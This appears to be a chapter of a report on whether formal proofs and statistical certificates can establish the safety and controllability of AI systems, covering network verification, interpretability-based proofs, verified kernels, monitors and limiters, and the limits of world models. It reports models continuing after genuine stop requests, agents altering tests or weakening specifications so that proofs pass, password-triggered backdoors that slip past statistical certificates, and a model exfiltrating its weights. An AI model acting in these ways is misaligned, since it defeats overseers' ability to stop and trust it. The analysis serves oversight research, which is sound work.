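The 2026 competition had two sets of such problems. The first, called cersyve, contains 12 networks with between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, for control tasks with two to six state variables, such as position and speed. Three tools solved all 12 problems, and half of the certificates were false. In the second set, tools must determine whether a learned controller stabilises a drone that moves in a vertical plane, a system with six state variables. Two tools solved all 80 problems, proving the property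 in 68 and refuting it in 12.

The amount of work can grow very quickly with each added variable. A verifier that had to divide each variable's range into 100 parts would have to check 10¹² boxes with six variables and 10²⁴ with twelve. Good tools need far fewer boxes because they treat large regions at once, so they may be able to verify some larger systems. The proof also depends on a description of how the machine moves, and in the drone problems that description is another neural network, trained to approximate the physics.

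### Why language models are harder

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a verifier that treats a language model as a black box must, in the worst case, try every possible input. Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs of just ten tokens. A practical proof would need a set of inputs with a simple description, such as all texts that match a certain pattern, and a way to reason about the whole set at once.

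Another obstacle is that text, unlike the shade of a pixel, does not vary smoothly. The sentence classifiers in the competition show one way around this. They sort messages to chatbots, for instance by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Researchers turned each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers, then took the smallest box containing them all. The verifier had to prove that every point in the box receives the same label. It found a counterexample in 662 of the 1,080 boxes.

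Some of those counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs cover only points in the box, and a rewording that the researchers did not think of may lie outside it.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that the main exact methods still work only for small networks, and that most defences of language models, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, have no provable guarantees. It predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. That seems plausible for properties such as robustness to a changed word. But a property like "never assists with a weapon" would have to be specified formally before more computing power could help verify it.

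### Proofs from understanding a model's insides

If researchers understood how a model reaches its answers, they could shorten a proof about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had about 8,300 parameters, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

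There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This gives an exact answer but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the list would multiply the count of possible inputs by 64.

The researchers then examined how the models worked. A transformer gives each item in its input some amount of attention, and these models gave far more to larger numbers. The models then copied the number that received the most. The order of the numbers hardly mattered. A proof could therefore consider only lists with at most three different numbers, assume the worst possible order, and still draw a conclusion about every list.

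| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Use the model's division into parts and consider only simple lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the parts work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about 4 million times less arithmetic than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is only a few percentage points lower. The third is shorter still, but guarantees much lower accuracy than the models achieve. Some of the 102 methods the researchers tried guaranteed practically nothing.

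Much of the loss comes from parts of the model that look like noise. Suppose a network has 10,000 small errors of up to 0.01 each, and its answer is safe as long as they add up to less than 5. If the errors point in random directions, their total will typically be about 1 or less. But a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives a total of 100. Unless researchers can explain why the errors cancel, the proof fails even though the model works. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle, and it gets worse as models gain more parts.

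A guarantee of 95 per cent accuracy also does not show which inputs make up the other 5 per cent. For a safety property, they might be exactly the inputs an attacker would choose. The method can handle measures other than average accuracy, but somebody would have to express the safety property as a score. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that continue this work, and presents the method mainly as a test of how well researchers understand a model. It works well as such a test because a wrong explanation produces a weak bound. To be useful for certification, it would have to advance far beyond models that find the largest of four numbers.

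### Statistical certificates for language models

Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee to cover the models that people use. Gagandeep Singh (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, argued in the keynote *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* that formal methods already apply to these models. He said that his frameworks can certify properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations, with stronger guarantees than benchmarks or attacks by testers provide.

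To produce a basic statistical certificate, an examiner defines a distribution of prompts, for example by listing topics, phrasings and follow-up questions and choosing among them at random. The examiner then draws a sample, counts the failures and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model never fails in 10,000 independent prompts, the examiner can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 0.03 per cent of prompts from that distribution.

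This is better than a benchmark score because it applies to every prompt in the distribution, not just a fixed list of questions. It also works for any model, whatever its size. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and certifies individual harmful prompts against every attack of a limited size, such as a few altered tokens or a short added ending. The method repeatedly alters each prompt at random and counts how often a detector still recognises it as harmful. A theorem then converts that rate into a guarantee about the worst such attack.

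Producing the certificates took a lot of computation. Each required a million samples, and the full set for 50 prompts took about two weeks on eight powerful graphics processors. Each certificate also had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the 50 was wrong could be as high as 50 per cent. The researchers do not claim 99 per cent confidence in all of them together.

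Long conversations weaken the guarantee further. If every reply is safe with probability 0.99, whatever came before, the simplest lower bound on the probability that all 20 replies in a conversation are safe is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. For 100 replies it is 37 per cent. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves on this bound by using the tendency of conversations to stay on similar subjects and of safe conversations to remain safe. Six language models did better in tests than the bounds required. The improved bound holds only if real conversations have these tendencies, and an attacker has reason to disrupt them by changing the subject.

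### Why 95 per cent confidence is not a proof

A proof over all inputs rules out any exception, whereas a statistical certificate can be correct even if the model has a disastrous one. Suppose a developer has planted a backdoor that activates when the user types a certain eight-letter password. There are about 209 billion possible passwords, so even if each of a million test prompts contained a random one, the chance of including the right one would be only about 1 in 209,000. The very low failure rate on the certificate would be accurate, but anyone who knew the password could still take over the model.

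The crucial assumption is the distribution, which describes how often the examiner expects each prompt. Attackers search for prompts that work and share them, so prompts that make up a millionth of the examiner's distribution could make up most of a criminal group's traffic. Even in ordinary use, a model that fails on 0.03 per cent of prompts would fail 300,000 times a day if it received a billion prompts a day.

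The 95 per cent describes the method, not the model, and means that the method gives a false limit at most once in 20 uses. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) used a looser standard, which allowed a 20 per cent chance of a false limit. Of its 89 certificates for language models' outputs, three gave false limits. That is well within the standard and shows that the method works as intended, but a proof checker would have rejected a false proof.

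This difference lets developers cheat. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing each test by luck. If its developer could run the test 14 times and submit only the best result, the chance of passing could reach about 51 per cent. The authority would therefore have to draw the prompts itself or record every attempt. With a formal proof, the number of attempts wouldn't matter.

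A regulator might still reasonably accept statistical certificates for harms that society can tolerate at a low rate, such as insecure code in an ordinary website. For loss of control, Russell's target is one in 100 million a year. Certifying that statistically would require an impractical number of samples, from a distribution that included whatever situation might lead a model to resist control.

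### How far these results are from controllability

| What researchers have established | Largest system | Relation to human control |
|---|---|---|
| A network gives acceptable advice in every encounter of a stated kind | 13,000 parameters | Rules out particular bad outputs, but does not cover what happens next |
| Small changes leave a photograph's label the same | 138 million parameters, or 1 to 2 billion with a special design | Very little |
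| A machine stays in a safe region or settles down | 4,000 parameters and six state variables in the 2026 competition | The closest, since it covers all later states, but sensors must be able to measure the danger |
| A transformer finds the largest of four numbers at least 95 per cent of the time | 8,300 parameters | None directly, though the method could suit other properties |
| A language model rarely fails on prompts from a stated distribution | Models in public use | Could cover obedience to stop requests, but without a proof |

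The results most relevant to controllability are about the smallest systems. VGG16 has more parameters than any other network in the competition, but the ChatGPT model that Russell discussed in 2023 was over 1,200 times larger. What α,β-CROWN proved about VGG16 also has almost nothing to do with control. The competition has used the same VGG16 problems since 2022, so its largest network has not grown in four years, although the tools have become much faster. Some researchers hope to close the gap in size by spreading the work over many processors, as in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026).

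One relevant property of a language model is fairly easy to state: if the last message is a correctly signed request to stop, the model's next action is to stop, whatever came earlier in the conversation. A verifier would have to cover every possible earlier conversation, which is far beyond current methods. The property is also false for most current models. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, at least six of the seven models sometimes carried on after a genuine request, so a perfect verifier would return a counterexample for each of those models.

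Developers would therefore first have to train a model that always stops, and only then could anyone prove that it does. Work on small controllers suggests how they might do this. Researchers train a network, look for a counterexample and train again until the proof succeeds. This method has worked with six variables and a few thousand parameters. An authority could reasonably require proofs for controllers of that size today, at least where engineers have a good description of the machine being controlled. No current developer could supply a proof of the stopping property for the network inside a large language model.

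## Proofs about the software around a network, and AI systems that write proofs

A developer who cannot prove that a language model will stop when asked can still try to prove that the operating system will end the model's processes. The developer then has to show only that the code that runs, confines and monitors the model does what it should, not that the model itself is good. Programmers write this code line by line, and researchers have known for decades how to prove properties of such code. They rarely did so for large programs because the work took years, but AI systems now do much of it.

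### What a proof of each part would establish

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests verifying limits on outgoing data, the boundaries between AI agents that share computers, and the logs that record what agents do. An authority could ask for proofs about these and several other parts of the software.

| Part | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
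| Operating system kernel | One program cannot read or change another's memory | Whether somebody gave a program too many permissions |
| Permission check | An action goes ahead only if the written policy allows it | Whether the policy is sensible |
| Network limiter | A machine sends out no more than a set amount of data a day | What the data contain |
| Model compiler, which translates a network into instructions for a chip | The instructions compute the same function as the network | Whether the network is safe |
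| Inference code, which runs the model for its users | Each user receives the output the model should give for that user's text | Whether the output is harmful |
| Monitor and log | The log contains every action, and the agent cannot alter it | Whether anybody notices a harmful action in it |

The network limiter could prevent a model from copying itself to another company's computers. If the model's parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes and the limiter allows 2 gigabytes of uploads a day, uploading them would take 500 days. If the site has ten machines and each has its own limit, the model could use all ten and finish in 50 days, so the specification should limit the site's total uploads. Even then, the limiter would not stop a short email containing instructions for a weapon.

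These proofs also depend on one another. A perfect permission check is useless if a kernel flaw lets the agent bypass it. A certifier would therefore need the kernel's proven guarantees to cover everything the permission check assumes about the kernel.

Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, writes in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) that inference code looks like a good candidate for formal proof because it has an unusually clean specification for such a large piece of software. An exact formula determines a language model's output from its parameters and the preceding text. Servers save time with shortcuts, such as processing many users' requests together and reusing earlier calculations when two requests begin with the same words. The task is to prove that the fast version gives the same results as the formula.

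His project, Keystone, is trying to build such software with funding from the UK's Safeguarded AI programme. A mistake in one of these shortcuts could send part of one customer's conversation to another, and a proof could rule that out. The proof would not make the model any safer to talk to, since correct inference code reproduces a dangerous answer as accurately as a harmless one.

In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, the American research organisation RAND recommends designing a data centre with only the features it needs and using formal methods for the parts that require the most assurance. RAND says developers could build one today with proven technology. But the centre would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An ordinary chatbot company would find it hard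 to work that way because it wants to change its software often and connect it to the internet.

### What proofs cost before AI

The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers proved correct with Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and verifying it took about 22 person-years, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). That is roughly three months of one person's work per 100 lines of C. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,500 person-years.

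Donaldson says the main proofs are about 165,000 lines long, or 19 lines for each line of C. CompCert, a verified compiler for C programs, needed less, with about 6,000 lines of compiler code and 32,000 lines of proof. Donaldson also cites a study of seL4 and other large projects which suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If so, a statement twice as long needs a proof four times as long, and the estimate for a million-line program may be much too low.

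Researchers kept seL4 small partly by running complex functions such as memory management outside the kernel, where the proof does not cover them. This is good design, because a fault outside the kernel can do less damage, but a company that says it uses a verified kernel may still run a great deal of unverified software on top of it.

Besides seL4, *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) lists as successes an internet router and the program that Amazon Web Services uses to decide who may access what, but it still describes industrial use as limited. Many existing programs are written in languages that lack the tools for verification, and companies do not always adopt verified code when it exists, as *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out.

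### What AI has changed

In 2020, a specialised AI system proved 19.4 per cent of 501 theorems from CompCert, and in 2024 another proved 48.3 per cent of a smaller selection. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports these figures and finds that general programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex now do better without specialised machinery.

AI has also become much better at vericoding, or writing a program together with its proof. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025) reported that ordinary language models succeeded on 27 per cent of tasks in Lean, a language for mathematics and programs, and on 82 per cent in Dafny, which automates more of the proof. By May 2026, GPT-5.4 could solve 95 per cent of a set of 423 Lean tasks in Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), which allowed up to 50 calls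 to the model per task and let it search a library of existing mathematics and correct its mistakes.

A success rate of 95 per cent is more useful for proofs than it would be for unchecked code. If a system needed 100 programs of this difficulty, about five would lack a proof, and the checker would identify them. A developer with five faulty programs among 100 unchecked ones would not know which they were. But the tasks in this set come with a specification already written, and Yao concludes that researchers need harder tasks taken from modern software.

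A September 2026 project is closer to what a certifier would need. Its two researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small kernel that universities use for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that the agents worked for 2,153 hours in total, with up to eight sessions running at once. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also paid for several cloud computers.

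At 2,000 hours a year, the seL4 proofs took about 44,000 working hours. The comparison is rough, because the two teams proved different things about different kernels, and the $3,000 leaves out the researchers' own time. The researchers gave the agents 6,058 prompts, or about one for every 13 minutes that agents were running, so the work was far from automatic. The fall in cost is still remarkable, and a university group or a small company could afford a project like this.

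In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes how he directed a small group of AI agents that produced application code, a verified compiler and a processor design, which he sent for manufacture, in five weeks. No person reviewed any of the proofs. Hickey concentrated on the designs and the statements the agents had to prove.

Donaldson gave up most of his work on formal proof about ten years ago because it was so hard to apply to large programs, but he now thinks AI may make it practical. He dates the change to the models of late 2025, which he used to complete a sizeable Lean proof even though he had never used Lean before. He is less hopeful about fully automatic methods that search every state a program can reach, because a more capable model cannot reduce the number of states.

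### A valid proof of a useless program

A proof checker cannot determine whether a statement was worth proving. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list can easily be proved to meet it.

A developer can add requirements, but excluding every wrong program takes several attempts. The table shows what a program could still return for the input 2, 1, 1.

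| Specification | Output it still allows |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Nothing |
| It is also as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains only numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| It also contains every number from the input | 1, 2, 2 |
| It also contains each number as often as the input does | 1, 1, 2 only |

The same mistake is more dangerous in a stop program. Suppose an AI system proves that every request from a listed operator stops the agent within one second. If the list of operators is empty, the statement is still true, but nobody can stop the agent. A user would notice on the first day that a sorting program returned nothing, but a company might not discover the empty list until an emergency.

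A specification can also define the output correctly but omit something else that matters. Inference code that reuses earlier calculations answers faster when a prompt begins with the same words as a recent one. One customer could therefore time the replies to find out what another had written, even if every output were exactly as specified. To prevent this, the specification would also have to cover response times.

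Letting AI write the specifications adds a further risk. Yao notes that programming agents sometimes change the tests they are supposed to pass, or write code that works only for the tested cases. An agent that may edit both the specification and the program could similarly weaken the specification until the proof is easy. A developer can prevent the crudest version of this by denying the agent permission to change the specification. But if the agent wrote the specification, a person has to read it carefully.

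An examiner who trusted the proof checker could skip CompCert's 32,000 lines of proof and even the compiler itself. They would still need to understand many of the definitions of the languages CompCert translates, which take up about 4,000 lines. That is less work than reading the proof, but errors in the definitions are hard to spot because a wrong definition can look reasonable.

Donaldson recommends testing specifications as well as reviewing them. For the sorting program, a tester could check whether the specification rejects wrong outputs, such as the ones in the table. This finds only the mistakes that the tester thinks of or that turn up in random trials, so it has the same weakness as testing a program. But a specification is usually shorter than the program, and if many developers use the same one, they can share the work of examining it.

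### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof about a program may no longer apply once the program changes. When the seL4 team added one new feature to the kernel, updating the proofs took about a person-year. The computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had argued in 1979 that real programs keep changing, and that there was no reason to think verifying a modified program would be easier than verifying the original.

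Even a change that doesn't affect what a program does can break some kinds of proof. Tools such as Dafny pass parts of a proof to an automatic solver, and renaming a variable can make the solver fail on something it previously proved. Donaldson reports that this problem grew with the size of Amazon's access-control program until it delayed new versions.

AI probably helps most with repairing proofs. The work is tedious, but the checker shows immediately whether a repair worked, so an agent can try hundreds of variations overnight. Donaldson sees growing evidence that language models are good at this, and thinks the 1979 argument would be much weaker if they could do most repairs automatically.

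A certifier would still have to review any change to the specification. Suppose a company changes its payment program 50 times a year, and five of those changes alter what the program is supposed to do. The certifier would review those five, while AI could repair the proofs for the other 45 and a computer could check them, without anyone reviewing the certificate. An authority could write this rule into the certificate. Following it would take far less work than reviewing every new version and would be safer than letting the company decide which changes matter.

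### Whether the proved program is the one that runs

Most proofs are about source code, the text that programmers write, while computers run a compiler's translation of it. If the compiler translates the code incorrectly, the running program may lack a property that the source code provably has. Neither a code review nor the proof would reveal such a fault, so researchers, including Donaldson and his colleagues, have tested Dafny's compiler with random programs.

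A developer can use a verified compiler or prove the property directly for the compiled program. Hickey links his proofs from the application down to the processor. The last step is an automatic check that two descriptions of the circuit are equivalent. Tools for a similar check, which compare a circuit with the program it is meant to implement, have contained errors. Donaldson's group found faults in major commercial ones, including some that could make a tool approve a wrong design, and the makers have fixed them. Donaldson is not convinced that bugs in verification tools are very dangerous in practice, but an authority would probably want to know which tools a certificate relied on.

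Someone also has to show that the company installed the certified program. Some chips can do this through attestation. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. An inspector then compares this fingerprint with the one on the certificate. Changing even one character of the program changes the fingerprint.

Cloud companies already have hardware that can do this. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the remaining obstacle is that customers cannot access it through the interfaces they use to send requests to a model, so a hospital using a chatbot over the internet cannot check what is answering. It looks like a law could solve this fairly quickly.

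Another method checks which model produced an answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) observes that two models with sufficiently different outputs must also differ in their internal activity. A checker can therefore test a record of that activity, which takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for earlier methods. Despite the paper's title, the test gives evidence only that a certain calculation took place, not that the model is safe. The method assumes that the developer trained the model correctly.

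Neither method shows whether the company is running another copy of the model elsewhere without the certified software. An inspector would have to establish that by other means, such as visiting the data centre or accounting for the company's chips. All of these proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as described.

### What cheap proofs do to the case against requiring them

Cost is now a much weaker objection to requiring proofs for software of moderate size. Two researchers verified a small kernel for a few thousand dollars and their own time, while NuScale spent over $500 million preparing a reactor design for certification. The other good objection is that what can be proved about a program is not what people most want to know about an AI system. Still, an authority could reasonably require proofs for software that stops an AI system or limits its payments or uploads, and small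 companies could comply. It should start with new programs written to be verified, since there is still little evidence that large existing ones can be.

Writing proofs faster does not weaken the objection about meaning. Nobody has a mathematical description of manipulation, so even a very fast AI system has no precise statement about it to prove. Having many proofs may even make this gap easier to overlook. A developer could submit 10,000 valid theorems about its software, and an examiner might need months to discover that none of them establishes a limit on what the agent can do with a customer's bank account.

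An authority could avoid this by writing the specifications itself and accepting only proofs of those statements. It would then need people who can judge a specification, and Donaldson expects AI to make deep expertise rarer. He says that learning a difficult formal language takes time and involves being lost for a while, and that people who can ask an AI system whenever they are stuck may never go through that. Fewer people would then be able to tell whether the authority had asked for the right proof, even though many more would know enough to produce one.

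## Whether a proof about a model holds in the world

An authority with excellent experts could ask for the right proof and still certify a system that hurts somebody, because the proof is about a mathematical description that the physical system may not match. Computer scientists and philosophers were arguing about this problem decades ago, over much smaller programs.

### The old quarrel over program verification

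Alan Turing proved a small program correct in 1949, and *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) traces the practice back to him and the mathematician John von Neumann. The philosopher James Fetzer made the best-known objection to program verification in *Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1988). He distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program, which makes a machine do things. People can prove facts about an algorithm much as they prove facts about triangles. But what a running program does also depends on the machine, so Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of its performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

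The payment program from the refund example shows what he meant. It provably pays at most 200 refunds a day and keeps the day's count in a memory chip. If one faulty bit changes the count from 200 to 72, the program will pay another 128 refunds, even though the proof is still valid.

Fetzer was right about this, but verifiers denied ever promising otherwise. The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that published his article, complained that he had misrepresented the verifiers' purpose as an absolute guarantee. Fetzer wrote in an online discussion that program verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics. Engineers use applied mathematics to calculate the load on a beam, and then somebody checks that the steel is as strong as the calculation assumed.

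DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had raised a different objection in 1979. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, argue about it and use the result in their own work. They expected program verification to fail because nobody would do that for the long, tedious proof of a program.

Proof checkers have largely resolved the 1979 paper's objection. Nobody has to read the proofs behind the seL4 kernel, because a computer can check them, and many people examine and use the same checker. Omohundro, in a comment under Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), blames the 1979 paper for setting computer science back by decades, but the amount of work proofs took before AI seems a likelier explanation. The objection still applies to the specification and the world model, because no checker can compare them with reality. People have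 to read them, argue about them and try them out.

### A safe distance between two cars

Rules for automated cars are a good example because the proof is short and the world model is simple physics. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They thought that testing alone could never provide enough evidence. They calculated that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it causes a death no more than once in a billion hours, and would have to start again after every change to its planning software.

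Their rule for following another car requires a gap of at least

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*,

or zero if this comes out negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Speed of the following car | 20 m/s |
| *u* | Speed of the car in front | 20 m/s |
| *t* | Time before the follower starts to brake | 1 s |
| *a* | The most the follower accelerates during that time | 2 m/s² |
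| *b* | The least the follower then brakes | 4 m/s² |
| *B* | The most the car in front brakes | 8 m/s² |

The formula covers the worst case, in which the leader brakes as hard as it can just as the follower is speeding up. During its response time, the follower travels 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop, while the leader needs 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

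To cover a whole journey, the rule also requires the follower to respond within *t* whenever the gap falls below *d*, and to brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the one in front, provided that the leader never brakes harder than *B* or rolls backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to prove that no such collisions occur, so a computer has checked the reasoning too.

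Suppose the road is wet and the follower can brake at only 3 metres per second squared. It needs 22²/6, or about 80.7 metres, to stop, which raises the safe gap to about 76.7 metres. A car that keeps the certified gap of 56.5 metres will hit the stationary leader at 11 metres per second, or about 40 kilometres an hour. Every step of the proof is still correct, but its conclusion applies only if the follower brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more.

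Rain would weaken the leader's braking too, and the old gap would be enough if that braking fell to about 4.4 metres per second squared, but a follower can't count on that. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes a leader that brakes on a cleared tyre track in the snow while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. It also lists a boulder that stops the leader abruptly, a puddle that wets the follower's brakes, and a lorry that spills slime eels across the road.

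### What the rule assumes about brakes and blame

Koopman and colleagues also found a problem in the formula itself. The original proof assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the leader, and the formula checks only where the two cars stop. Suppose the follower is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the leader is travelling at 20 and brakes at 4. Ignoring the response time, the formula requires a gap of 30²/16 − 20²/8 = 6.25 metres. But before their speeds match, the follower gains (30 − 20)²/(2 × (8 − 4)) = 12.5 metres on the leader, so cars that start 6.25 metres apart would collide after about 0.7 seconds.

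Koopman and colleagues corrected the formula for such cases as part of a joint project to have outsiders validate the rule, much like the social process that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis thought verification would never have. A proof checker would have rejected a proof that claimed to cover these cars, but only after someone had thought to consider them.

The specification is also narrower than the word "safe" suggests. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues required only that an automated car never cause an accident. They based this on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. If all drivers obeyed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents. But a car that obeys the rules meets its specification even if a lorry swerves into it and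 injures its passengers.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* defends this definition by pointing out that people judge human drivers the same way. That is reasonable for traffic, where courts already decide who was at fault. But a certificate should state plainly that it covers only blame for accidents, because a passenger who reads "provably safe" will probably think it means nobody gets hurt.

Somebody also has to choose the numbers. If *B* were infinite, every car would have to treat the one in front as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. If *B* is low, some real cars will brake harder than the proof assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, which means deciding how much risk to accept for better traffic flow.

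### Dickson's case against guarantees for AI

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification would not provide strong guarantees against the AI threats that matter most. Ammann, who now directs the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, quotes his main arguments and answers them. Dickson starts from Fetzer's point that a proof covers only a simplified picture of the world. For instance, engineers verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander, but nobody proved that the lander would land.

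Ammann accepts this, but replies that a model can be true without being exact. If a model's only claim is that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it is correct at 20 degrees and at 49. Researchers call this a sound overapproximation, because the model includes everything that can really happen and some things that can't. Another example is "the follower brakes at 4 or more", which is true of a car that brakes at 5 or at 7.

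The proof about the two cars needs only limits on six quantities, which refutes Dickson's claim that a guarantee needs detailed and complete data about the starting conditions. But a limit can still be wrong, as one was on the wet road, and only measurement can show whether it holds.

Dickson also accused advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe correctly replied that the guaranteed safe AI framework of Dalrymple and colleagues requires a quantified limit on risk. The accusation fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they wrote that no AI can do what is provably impossible, though they can prove only that something is impossible in a model.

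Dickson's most serious premise is that the gravest threats are too complicated to model. He argued that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a human body in detail. Ammann replies that a checker could compare each protein in the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This would also block some helpful gene therapies, but it would take far less work than simulating a body.

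Her reply shows that a useful model can leave out most of the biology, but not that this particular model is sound. A DNA sequence that cannot enter a human cell might still code for a poison or damage crops, so the certificate would have to be explicitly limited to infection of people. Ammann concedes that the full scheme is too hard for now.

In Omohundro's version, a biosafety board approves a list of sequences, and the DNA machine provably makes nothing else. This avoids having to prove anything about biology, because the proof only has to cover a comparison with the list, which ordinary software verification can handle. Researchers would have to wait for the board whenever they wanted something new, and the board would have to consider what people could assemble from approved pieces. This is probably the best answer to Dickson, but it accepts much of his argument, because the board still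 has to judge, without proof, that the approved sequences are harmless.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not soon enough with models and specifications, which he thought were the harder part. Ammann expected AI assistants to help with those too, by suggesting pieces of a model and finding surprising consequences of a draft. AI has since become very good at proofs, as the work on the xv6 kernel shows. That supports their shared prediction that AI would help with proofs, but it is little evidence of whether AI can produce a reliable model of a power grid or a virus.

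Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes a milder view than Dickson. He likes formal verification and wants researchers to pursue it among other methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He also thinks formal reasoning about a large model's parameters is hopeless. Ammann largely agrees, and says the goal of her approach is guarantees about a model of the world, not about the network.

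### Why Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask for a proof

In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that it is probably impossible, even in principle, to prove that a superintelligence will be good, because people may be wrong about how the world works. They want nobody to build superintelligent AI at present, which sometimes leads people to assume that they are holding out for such a proof, but they reject this.

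Their example is an attack on computer memory called rowhammer. A chip's circuit diagram may imply that a program cannot change a certain memory cell. But if the program changes the cells on either side rapidly enough, electrical interference can alter the one between them. An attacker could therefore break into the system even if a proof of its security, based on the diagram, was valid.

The example also weakens one of Omohundro's arguments. He points out that every engineering discipline uses simplified models to deal with a complicated world, and that chip designers have design rules that give strong assurance their chips will work. Such rules may be good enough for ordinary programs and still fail against an attacker who searches for a pattern of use that nobody planned for. Omohundro accepts that proofs against physical attack need a model of the device and of what the attacker can do,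 but nobody knows how to list what a superintelligent attacker can do.

He makes a stronger case when he says that a complex system without a proof probably has flaws, and that powerful AI will find them. Proof is therefore a necessary part of security, but rowhammer shows why it isn't sufficient.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people can be wrong about the world, but this applies to every proof about a physical object, including the one about the two cars. It is a reason not to expect certainty, but a proof with stated assumptions may still be worth having. They would presumably disagree in the case of a superintelligence, because it could look for whatever the assumptions had missed.

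Their case for stopping doesn't depend on this. They approve of society taking justified risks, but they think superintelligence built with present knowledge would predictably kill everyone. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, whose passengers should not be discussing the seat belts. Anyone who doubts that prediction will need a reason to stop other than the limits of proof.

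An authority that adopted this view would apply a different rule from the Future of Life Institute's, although both rules would keep the same systems off the market today. The institute requires a proof of controllability for its highest permitted tier, so that tier would stay closed permanently if no such proof is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares could in principle accept weaker evidence from people who understood what they were building well enough to make the risk reasonable.

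### Which harms a specification can describe

The harms in these arguments differ in whether anyone can specify them and whether anyone could tell if the world model had failed.

| Harm to prevent | What a specification can say | What the proof assumes | How people could notice a false assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program alters another's memory | It writes only to its own addresses | A cell changes only when the computer writes to it | Checks for unexpected changes in memory |
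| A power line fails | Voltage stays within stated limits | Limits on demand and on equipment faults | Voltmeters |
| A car hits the one in front | The gap never reaches zero | Limits on braking and response time | Brake tests, weather data and radar |
| A DNA machine makes a pathogen | It makes only sequences on an approved list | The machine makes what its software orders | Analysis of samples of its output |
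| A chatbot manipulates its user | Nothing precise yet | A model of how people form beliefs | No reliable method |
| A reader misuses an answer | Nothing precise yet | Who the reader is and what they will do | Usually only after the harm |

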